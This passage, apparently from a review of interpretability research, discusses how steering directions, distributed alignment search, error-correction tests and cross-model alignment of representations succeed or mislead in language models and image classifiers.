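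The difference of means between the two kinds of question was also a perfect detector. When the researchers added it to the activations, the model refused less often and made up more answers, but we would expect a direction for "I don't know this" to do the opposite. A difference of means includes everything that differs between two groups of prompts, and later layers may use parts of it for something else. In Gemma, much of the activation helped copy the name from the question. At layer 25, the logit lens gave the fragment "Nor" a probability of about 99 per cent, and removing a detection direction hardly changed this.

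Galeone and colleagues built that detection direction by averaging the unembedding vectors of cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", and subtracting the average for confident ones, such as "The". They built a refusal direction in the same way from words such as "No" and "cannot". The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of 83 degrees. It was between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four models they tested and almost identical before and after Gemma's training as an assistant. They interpret this as a stable sign that detection and control are separate in language models.

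The overlap between the word lists is a simpler explanation for the angle. "I" counts positively in both directions, "The" counts negatively in both, and "It" counts positively in one and negatively in the other. If all token vectors had the same length and were at right angles to each other, this overlap alone would produce a cosine of 0.11. We would then expect a similar value in every model, whatever it does with invented names, so the angle is weaker evidence than the failed intervention.

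Output format gave a different result. When asked for data in JSON, Gemma always wrapped it in a code block. Subtracting the unembedding vector for the code-block marker from the one for an opening brace gave a vector that could both detect this habit and, when added with enough strength, remove it on every test question. None of 100 random directions did so. But the difference of means for the same habit was nearly perpendicular to this vector. Galeone and colleagues therefore warn against using the cosine between a detector and a controller to predict whether a behaviour can be steered. For invented names, their two perfect detectors had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other, so there was no single detection direction to compare.

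They then turned the vocabulary-based detector 15 degrees towards refusal. Adding the turned vector raised refusals from 40 to 73 per cent for obviously invented names and from 13 to 60 per cent for more plausible ones, with 30 questions in each group. It caused only one new mistake on 55 questions about real things. The comparison was with no steering, so it doesn't show that turning the vector helped. In a smaller trial with 20 invented names, the refusal rate was between 80 and 90 per cent at every angle from 0 to 90 degrees. As in Braun's experiments, quite different vectors had similar effects.

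### Learning a rotation to fit a hypothesis

So far, researchers have chosen a direction and then tested it. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, begins with a hypothesis about the steps of the model's computation and searches for directions that fit it. A single test works like this:

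1. Run the model on two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Rotate both activations at some layer to new axes.
3. Replace some coordinates of the base activation with those of the source.
4. Rotate the result back and let the model finish.
5. Check whether the answer is the one the hypothesis predicts if only the variable in question had changed.

The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until this accuracy is as high as possible.

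Geiger and colleagues illustrate why the rotation matters with a tiny network that answers "true" only if two inputs, p and q, are both 1. It computes h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q, and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The hypothesis is that it stores p and q separately and then combines them. With (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source, replacing the stored p should change the answer to "true". Copying h₁ from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers "false", and the hypothesis seems to fail. But the weights have rotated the inputs by 20 degrees. Turning the axes back recovers p and q as the coordinates. Copying the first coordinate from the source and rotating forward again gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, so the network answers "true".

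In a larger network that judged whether two pairs of objects were both equal or both unequal, DAS found axes with 100 per cent accuracy for a hypothesis with one variable per pair. It also reached 100 per cent in a language model that judged whether one sentence implies another, using a variable for whether one word implies another (such as "dog" implying "mammal"). On closer examination, this variable broke down into separate representations of the two words, so a perfect score was compatible with two accounts of what the model had stored.

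The method also doesn't determine every axis. If we copy two coordinates at once, the result depends only on the plane their axes span, so rotating the axes within that plane changes no prediction. In the original method, a researcher had to choose how many coordinates to copy. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a version that learns this number along with the rotation.

### When a swap works for the wrong reason

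A search that selects directions by whether intervening on them produces the right outputs can find a direction the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the effect can come from a dormant pathway, which could change the output but plays no part in the behaviour under study.

Suppose three coordinates of an activation are (1, 1, 0) when the right answer is "yes" and (−1, −1, 0) when it is "no". The model's score for "yes" is the first coordinate plus twice the third. The second coordinate doesn't affect the score, and the third is always zero on ordinary inputs.

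The direction halfway between the second and third axes is (0, 0.71, 0.71). Activations for "yes" have a coordinate of 0.71 along it, and those for "no" have −0.71. If we copy the "yes" value into a "no" activation, we get (−1, 0, 1), and the score changes from −1 to −1 + 2 = 1, the same as for a real "yes". This makes the direction appear to carry the answer, even though the first coordinate, which normally determines the answer, is still −1. Copying the second or third coordinate alone would not change the score, because the model ignores the second and the third is the same in both activations.

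Makelov and colleagues conclude only that a successful swap needs further evidence, not that swapping experiments are useless. In the example, we could swap the two parts of the direction separately, or notice that the third coordinate has taken a value that never occurs on ordinary inputs.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The objection to the definition has some force, because the direction in which a concept moves an activation usually differs from the one that later layers read, as the earlier example with "cat" and "happy" showed. Even a direction that correctly describes the concept may therefore have a part that does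 not affect later layers. But in the (−1, 0, 1) example, a perfect swap still gives the wrong account of the ordinary computation, so further evidence is still needed.

### With enough freedom, every hypothesis fits

DAS originally allowed only rotations, but researchers can replace the rotation with any invertible map. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method in this general form, with an extra subspace for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without limits on the map, it can perfectly align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves the task.

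The proof also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, that each gives a different activation at every layer, that every answer can be reached from every layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Roughly, the theorem holds because each activation identifies its input, like a serial number. A sufficiently complicated map can translate each activation into the values that the algorithm's variables would have for that input. After we swap some of these values, the reverse map can turn the result into an activation that leads to the required answer, so the map performs the computation that we were trying to find in the network.

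Language models that had learned nothing confirmed the danger. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one internal variable for the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear map, it reached an accuracy of 100 per cent on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. (The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, so this result goes beyond it.)

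Linear maps, by contrast, came close to perfect accuracy in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model only once training was complete, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. A good score with a linear map is therefore some evidence about the model. But Sutter and colleagues point out that using only linear maps assumes that models store information linearly, which is part of what we want to know. Using only linear maps can also affect where a variable seems to be. In a small network for comparing pairs, they worked much worse in the third layer than in the first, while nonlinear maps worked almost perfectly in all three.

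DAS resembles Procrustes rotation, in which psychologists turned the axes towards a chosen target and found support even in random numbers. DAS also begins with a target and has a lot of freedom to reach it, since choosing one direction in 4,096 dimensions means choosing 4,095 angles. But its target is harder to reach because the model's later layers are fixed, the outputs must change in specific ways, and researchers can measure accuracy on inputs they didn't use in the search. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, accuracy for one hypothesis, that a network simply stores its first input, stayed at about 50 per cent even with nonlinear maps, though they attribute this to maps that weren't flexible enough.

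The remedies are also similar. Researchers can run the same search on a model with random weights, since Sutter and colleagues note that earlier work had sometimes found above-chance scores on such models. They can also test rival hypotheses, because even when one algorithm reaches 100 per cent accuracy, another might score as well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that this score means every tested swap has the same effect in the network and in the algorithm. Reporting accuracy for maps of increasing complexity would be more informative than a single score, because simpler maps were enough later in training.

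### Comparing a direction with its mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, test directly whether a model treats a named direction differently from its neighbours, which none of the previous tests do. They reason that a network with more concepts than dimensions must suppress the small errors caused by overlapping directions, so it should respond more strongly to a push along one concept's direction than to an equally large push along a mixture of several.

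In ordinary language models, small changes to activations have little effect on later layers, but the effect rises quickly once the changes pass a certain size. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim turned activations at an early layer towards one direction, another, and mixtures of the two, without changing the activations' length. They recorded how far they had to turn them to change activations near the end of the model by a fixed amount.

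Suppose we measure each direction in units such that a push of 1 along it reaches this threshold. If a mixed push has components x and y, they model the threshold as

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

For p = 2, the curve is a circle, which looks the same however we turn it, so no direction in the plane is special. (If we hadn't adjusted the units, it would have been an ellipse. The model could then be more sensitive in some directions than in others, but it couldn't favour many more directions than it has dimensions.) For larger p, the curve bulges outwards between the two axes, so a mixture needs a larger push than either direction alone.

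In an equal mixture, x and y are both 2^(−1/p), so the length of the push is √2 × 2^(−1/p) = 2^(1/2 − 1/p). This is 1 for p = 2 and 1.046 for p = 2.3, so the mixture must be pushed about 5 per cent further than for p = 2. Even if p were infinite, it would have to be pushed only 41 per cent further.

These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, with the last column calculated from the median:

| Directions | Median p | Mean p (95% interval) | Extra push for an equal mixture |
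|---|---|---|---|
| Differences of means for concepts | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 4.6% |
| Most active sparse autoencoder directions | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 3.1% |
| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.6% |
| Differences between random groups of texts | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 0.3% |
| Random directions | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 0.3% |
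| Principal components | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | −0.5% |

The concepts included gender, wealth, natural languages and programming languages. The differences between random groups are a particularly good control because they are calculated the same way but without a shared concept. The principal components also behaved like random directions, which is another reason not to assume that they are the model's own axes.

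The result for concepts also held in five other models, which have 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Across all models and variations of the experiment, the median was between 2.11 and 2.50. The control figures come only from Gemma, so we can directly compare concepts with controls only in that model.

This test could settle questions that correlations leave open. Suppose a model is equally sensitive to "formal" and "polite", and p is 2.3 for this pair. "Deference" and "formal rather than polite" are equal mixtures of these two directions, and mixing them equally gives back one of the originals. If we measured this second pair instead, the mixture would need a smaller push than either direction, and p would be about 1.8. The two descriptions therefore make different predictions, even though they fit the activations equally well.

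However, the test doesn't determine the angle precisely. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated the concept directions towards random ones, p fell smoothly from 2.4 to 2. They also tested an artificial network whose true directions they knew. There, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions about 37 degrees away from them (a cosine of about 0.8). The concept directions in language models, with a p of 2.4, could therefore be about 37 degrees away from directions with a higher p. The artificial network is too different from a language model for us to rely on the exact numbers.

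A high p also isn't enough to identify a concept. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest p and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. They add that the resistance to small pushes may be a more general robustness that models learn in training, rather than error correction. Even then, the difference between the concept directions and the controls would still need explaining.

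The J-lens, which assigns each token the direction that on average makes the model more likely to output it, did less well on this test. In a follow-up, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested 100 pairs of J-lens directions for Chinese words at layer 36 of Qwen3.6 27B. They concluded that these directions are probably not aligned with the model's features or favoured by its error correction, although differences of means in the same model passed the test. Since the J-lens seems to work well otherwise, they have less confidence in both the J-lens and their test.

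The two methods may not conflict, because J-lens vectors are readout vectors. A readout vector needn't point in the direction a concept moves the activation, so pushing along a good one can amount to pushing along a mixture. The evidence is also limited to Chinese words. In English, only one pair of J-lens directions was close enough to perpendicular for the usual version of the test.

### Following a curve instead of a line

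All these interventions move activations in straight lines. For some concepts, the activations lie on a curve, such as the circle formed by the days of the week. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 and we move from Monday to Thursday in a straight line. The halfway point is only 0.22 from the centre, so it isn't very close to any day. The nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, are 0.81 away, Monday and Thursday are 0.97 away, and Saturday, the farthest, is 1.22 away.

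Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved paths through the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Moving activations along this curve made the most likely answer move through the days in order. Moving them along a straight line instead made probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle of the line, the combined probability of unrelated words was sometimes higher than that of any single relevant answer.

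To measure how unnatural the answers were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted another curve to the model's ordinary probabilities for the possible answers. They then added up how far the probabilities strayed from it during each intervention:

| | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The straight paths strayed 2.8 times as far on average. This is partly expected, because the curved path passes through the average activation for each answer along the way, computed from prompts where that answer was correct. A chain of short straight lines from one day to the next would probably also have done well. The comparison shows that the choice of path matters, but not that this particular smooth curve is necessary.

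A second experiment avoids much of this problem by working backwards. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a natural sequence of output probabilities and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring those activations to lie on the curve. The paths they found were closer to the curve than straight lines were. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, the paths scored 0.77 for days and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.42 and 0.24 for straight lines. However, the search was limited to 32 principal components of the activations, which excluded many other possible paths.

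These experiments test a shape instead of a set of named axes, so the results don't depend on how we rotate the axes of the weekday circle. Researchers still have to choose the concept, the prompts and the layer, and curves that fit one set of questions may not fit another.

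## Do separately trained models have the same directions?

A direction found in only one model could be an accident of that model's training, so it would be useful to know whether other models have it too. But separately trained models can store the same information in different coordinates, so "the same direction" could mean several things:

- Models agree about relations if concepts that are close together in one are also close together in the other.
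- They agree after alignment if a change of axes, worked out from some concepts, also carries other concepts to the right places.
- They agree about individual axes if the same directions are special in both. For example, both might have a "formal" and a "polite" direction rather than "deference" and "formal rather than polite".

Most of the evidence is about relations and alignment.

### What identical predictions guarantee

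As we saw, we can apply any invertible linear map to a model's final activations without changing its predictions, as long as we adjust the token vectors to compensate. We also saw that, under one condition, the final activations of two models with the same next-token probabilities can differ only by such a map. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) gives a short proof.

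Let f(x) be the final activation for a text x, and g(a) the vector for token a. The token's score is the dot product of the two, so the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is the dot product of f(x) with the difference between their vectors. If a second model, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities, then

(g(a) − g(b)) · f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b)) · f′(x)

Each pair of tokens gives one such equation. If activations have M dimensions, M suitable pairs are enough to find a single matrix that converts f(x) to f′(x) for every text.

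Suppose two models have two-dimensional activations and three tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe". For some text, both models give a log-ratio of 2 for "yes" against "maybe" and 1 for "no" against "maybe". Each model's activation must have these values as its dot products with the model's two difference vectors. If the first model's difference vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), its activation must be (2, 1). If the second model's are (1, 1) and (0, 2), its activation must be (1.5, 0.5). In general, an activation of (a, b) in the first model corresponds to (a − b/2, b/2) in the second.

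The condition, called diversity, is that M pairs of tokens have linearly independent difference vectors in both models. This takes at least M + 1 tokens. With only "yes" and "no", there would be one equation for two unknowns. Language models usually meet the condition easily because they have far more tokens than dimensions. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions.

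In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) drop this condition and allow the models to have different numbers of dimensions. They show that a linear map then connects only the parts of the activations that affect the probabilities. If no token vector uses a third coordinate, for example, that coordinate could be any function of the text in one model and an unrelated function in the other.

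They also ask which linear properties all models with the same probabilities must share. One example is whether the difference between the token vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the part of the space that matters, the differences are parallel exactly when the log-ratio of the probabilities for one pair is always a fixed multiple of the log-ratio for the other. So if they are parallel there in one model, they must be in any model with the same probabilities. Outside that part of the space, the differences needn't be parallel.

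Another example is adding a question to a text, such as "Is the text written in English?" Suppose the activation after the question is a linear function of the activation before it, plus a constant. A linear probe on the earlier activation can then predict the relative odds of "yes" and "no". Marconato and colleagues prove that if this property involves only the parts of the activations that affect the probabilities, then either all models with the same probabilities have it or none do.

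These theorems don't guarantee that angles match, because a linear map can stretch and shear the space. They also don't cover earlier layers, where two models could reach the same answer by different steps. Consistent with this, the last layers were more linearly related than three earlier ones when Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences.

### Why similar predictions are not enough

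No two separately trained models make exactly the same predictions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that models can make almost identical predictions while their final activations are far from linearly related.

To see how, consider two image classifiers with two-dimensional activations. Each places pictures of the four classes at these points:

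| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dog | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Car | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Truck | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

Suppose each label's vector points in the same direction as its pictures and has length 10. Given a picture of a cat, both models assign "cat" a probability of 99.99 per cent and differ only in how they divide the remaining 0.01 per cent. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, a standard measure of how much they differ, is about 0.0005. Lengthening the label vectors brings it as close to zero as we like.

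But no linear map connects the two models. A linear map would have to keep opposite directions opposite, and "cat" is opposite "car" in the first model but opposite "dog" in the second. Even the relations between concepts differ, since "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "car" in the first model and closer to "car" than to "dog" in the second.

Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in real classifiers. Some networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, performed about equally well but had quite dissimilar activations. The problem may be less severe for language models, because the next word is often uncertain and a model has to get the probabilities of many alternatives right. Nielsen and colleagues define a stricter measure of how close two models are, which compares the logarithms of their probabilities, so differences in the probabilities of unlikely answers count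 too. They prove that models close by this measure do have similar activations. In their experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure.

### Moving a dictionary between models

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia 70M that differ in their random starting weights. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one copy, applied it to the activations of the others, and measured how much of the variance it explained. A negative value means the reconstruction was worse than predicting the average activation.

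McCann then ran pairs of models on the same texts, used a Procrustes rotation to match one model's activations to the other's, and tried the autoencoder again. The ranges below are across layers:

| | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Average correlation between a direction's strengths in the two models | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
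| Directions with a correlation above 0.5 | 0 to 8% | 15 to 51% |

A rotation can't stretch or bend anything, so the recovery is good evidence that the clouds of activations have similar overall shapes, but weaker evidence that they contain the same concepts. In a much smaller model that McCann trained to process brackets, the autoencoder explained 98 to 99 per cent of the variance of rotated activations from other copies. It also explained 94 to 98 per cent for Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, so lining up the directions of greatest variance could account for most of the recovery. The correlations test individual directions more directly, and most directions matched only modestly.

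McCann also argues that the rotations are uniformly random. In 512 dimensions, a random rotation should be about √(2 × 512) = 32 from the identity matrix, which represents no rotation, measured by the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. The rotations' average distance was 31.99. Their eigenvalues, which describe the angles through which they turn different planes, were also distributed as expected for random rotations.

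Many rotations that aren't random would also pass these tests. For example, moving each of the 512 coordinates one place along the list gives a distance of exactly 32 from no rotation, and the eigenvalues are spread evenly. McCann ruled out simple reorderings like this one with another test, but the results show only that the rotations have no obvious connection to the original coordinates. The tests could also miss a few exceptions, such as the special coordinates that Adam creates. A random rotation is still a reasonable first guess, since a transformer's architecture allows any rotation of the residual stream and the starting weights have no preferred axes.

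The axes also turn during a single training run. In one layer of one copy, an autoencoder from one stage of training explained −86 per cent of the variance at another stage, but 73 per cent after rotation. The fitted rotation was at a distance of 16.81 from no rotation, about half the distance between separately trained copies. McCann cautions that this is a single comparison.

The evidence on steering vectors is weaker. McCann took three differences of means from one copy, including one for positive and negative sentiment, and added them to the other copies without rotating them. They changed the other copies' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but measured only the size of the change, which can't show that the effect was reversed. If the axes differ by a random rotation, an unrotated vector is a random direction for the other model.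 McCann's paper claims that rotation makes steering vectors transferable, but the accompanying post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, lists this among the predictions still to be tested.

### A puzzle about matching dictionaries

McCann's other main result seems to contradict the random rotations. McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each copy and paired the directions in their dictionaries by cosine similarity, without rotating anything first. At intermediate layers, at least 99 per cent of directions had a match with a cosine above 0.5, and the average cosine was between 0.91 and 0.93.

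This shouldn't happen if the two models' axes differ by a random rotation. Unrelated directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, and the best match among 4,096 of them would be about 0.16.

A decoder has to rebuild activations in its own model's coordinates, so if "cat" points in a different direction in the second model, that model's decoder direction for "cat" must point there too. This conflicts with McCann's explanation that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated axes.

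A likelier explanation is that the dictionaries started from the same random numbers and training barely moved them, though McCann doesn't report the starting values. If two matching directions each ended up with a cosine of 0.96 to a shared starting point, and moved away from it in unrelated ways, their cosine with each other would be 0.96² ≈ 0.92, which is what McCann found. Directions that never became active might not have moved at all. As we saw earlier, dictionaries kept close to a random start can reconstruct activations almost as well as fully trained ones.

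Training the dictionaries from different random starts would test this explanation. Until someone does, the cosines near 0.9 aren't good evidence that the models learned the same features. This doesn't undermine the rotation result, which used the models' activations and only one dictionary. But that result also comes from a single author and two kinds of small model, the larger with about 70 million parameters.

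### Comparing what words do in 45 models

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) studied much larger models, using J-lens directions instead of sparse dictionaries. Its 45 models included 19 image classifiers and 23 language models, which came from five families and had 160 million to 32 billion parameters.

To compare two language models, they took 1,456 English words that are single tokens in all five families. For each model, they subtracted the average J-lens vector from each word's vector and made a table of the cosines between all pairs of words. They then measured the tables' similarity with centred kernel alignment, which is 1 if the tables are proportional and about 0 if they are unrelated. Each table compares words within one model, so the two models don't need to be aligned with each other.

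| Comparison between families | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors in late layers | 0.78 |
| The same, after removing statistics about which words occur together | 0.72 |
| Token vectors from the unembedding matrix alone | 0.64 |
| Trained token vectors, with the other layers reset to random weights | 0.57 |
| J-lens vectors with the words shuffled | 0.002 |

So much of the agreement is already present in the token vectors, but the trained layers add to it.

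Cosines can change when the axes change, so Murphy and Brostow also used a measure that stays the same under any invertible change of axes. It weights the J-lens vectors by the covariance of the activations, and so captures how two words' J-lens scores vary together across texts. Agreement in late layers was 0.91 on this measure. Some of this agreement could have come from the models responding to the same kind of text. But when the researchers kept the activations and replaced the J-lens with the token vectors alone, agreement fell to 0.58, and with the J-lens of randomly reset layers it was 0.54.

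They then tested whether a rotation could align the directions of different models. For 56 pairings of language models from different families, they fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to carry the J-lens vectors of 300 other words from one model to the other. Adding the vector for "dog" should also raise the probability of "puppy", and by more than that of "carburetor". They compared these side effects on 2,499 other words for each rotated vector and the receiving model's own vector for the same word. The average correlation was 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in late ones. Rotations fitted on shuffled words gave no positive correlation.

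The best linear map did a little better, at 0.85 and 0.78. A rotation that also stretched some directions more than others reached 0.84 and 0.77, so stretching explains most of the linear map's advantage. Rotations of ordinary activations also transferred well, with a correlation of 0.81, so the agreement isn't specific to the J-lens.

It's unclear why a rotation should be enough. Normalization fixes the angles within each model's residual stream, but it doesn't force two models to have the same angles. When Murphy and Brostow replaced normalization with another operation in a small image classifier, rotations still recovered as large a share of the linear map's effect.

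### Why alignment doesn't identify axes

Suppose two models both place sentences on the plane of formality and politeness, but the second model's plane is turned by 30 degrees. A Procrustes rotation will line up all the sentences. It will also map every direction in the first model's plane, including "formal" and "deference", to its counterpart in the second. Successful transfer of "formal" therefore doesn't show that "formal" is privileged over "deference" in either model.

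Agreement about the relations between vectors has the same limitation. Murphy and Brostow show that a rotation can line up two sets of vectors perfectly, apart from their overall scale, exactly when the lengths and angles within one set match those within the other. Rotating the axes doesn't change lengths or angles, so we can't use them to identify which axes are special.

We would need stronger assumptions to identify individual axes. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) makes the general point that recovering each hidden variable separately is strictly harder than recovering partial information about them. For language models, we could look for special directions separately in each model, for example by testing whether the model responds more strongly to a push along some directions than along their mixtures. We could then check whether a rotation fitted on other data carries one model's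 special directions to the other's. Neither McCann nor Murphy and Brostow did this. McCann's correlations come closest, but they use the first model's dictionary for both models, so they don't show that the second model has special directions of its own in the same places.

The neurons of image networks have special axes, but the studies we discussed earlier gave mixed evidence on whether separately trained networks share them.

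### Shared models or shared data?

Even if models do agree, the reason may be the text they learned from. If "easy" and "easiest" are related in text in the same way as "lucky" and "luckiest", any model that predicts the text accurately enough will have parallel directions for the two pairs. The five families of language models probably learned from heavily overlapping collections of web pages, so we should expect many such similarities.

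Murphy and Brostow's control for word statistics lowered the agreement only from 0.78 to 0.72, but language models also learn patterns in text that such statistics miss. Another of their experiments suggests how much simple statistics can capture. They rotated word vectors into a model that answers questions about images, to change which object it identified. This worked on 87 per cent of tests with J-lens vectors from language models, and on 51 per cent with GloVe vectors, which are computed from counts of how often words occur near each other.

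The 19 image classifiers provide the best evidence that shared text isn't the whole explanation. They learned to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered classes and never saw any text. Murphy and Brostow fitted rotations between these models and the language models using the names of some classes, then tested the rotations on 120 other classes. In all 437 pairings, rotated vectors from the language model raised the image classifier's score for the intended class on average. Transfer from image classifiers to language models also worked.

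However, the effects were only 23 per cent as large as those of the receiving models' own vectors for the image classifiers, and 20 per cent as large for the language models. About two thirds of the increase for the image classifiers also went to closely related classes. The intended class rose more than all its close relatives in 47 per cent of tests, compared with 29 per cent by chance. This suggests that the models agree mainly about broad categories, and much less about what distinguishes the classes within them. The image classifiers also learned from human categories, even without reading any text, because people had chosen the classes and labelled the photographs.
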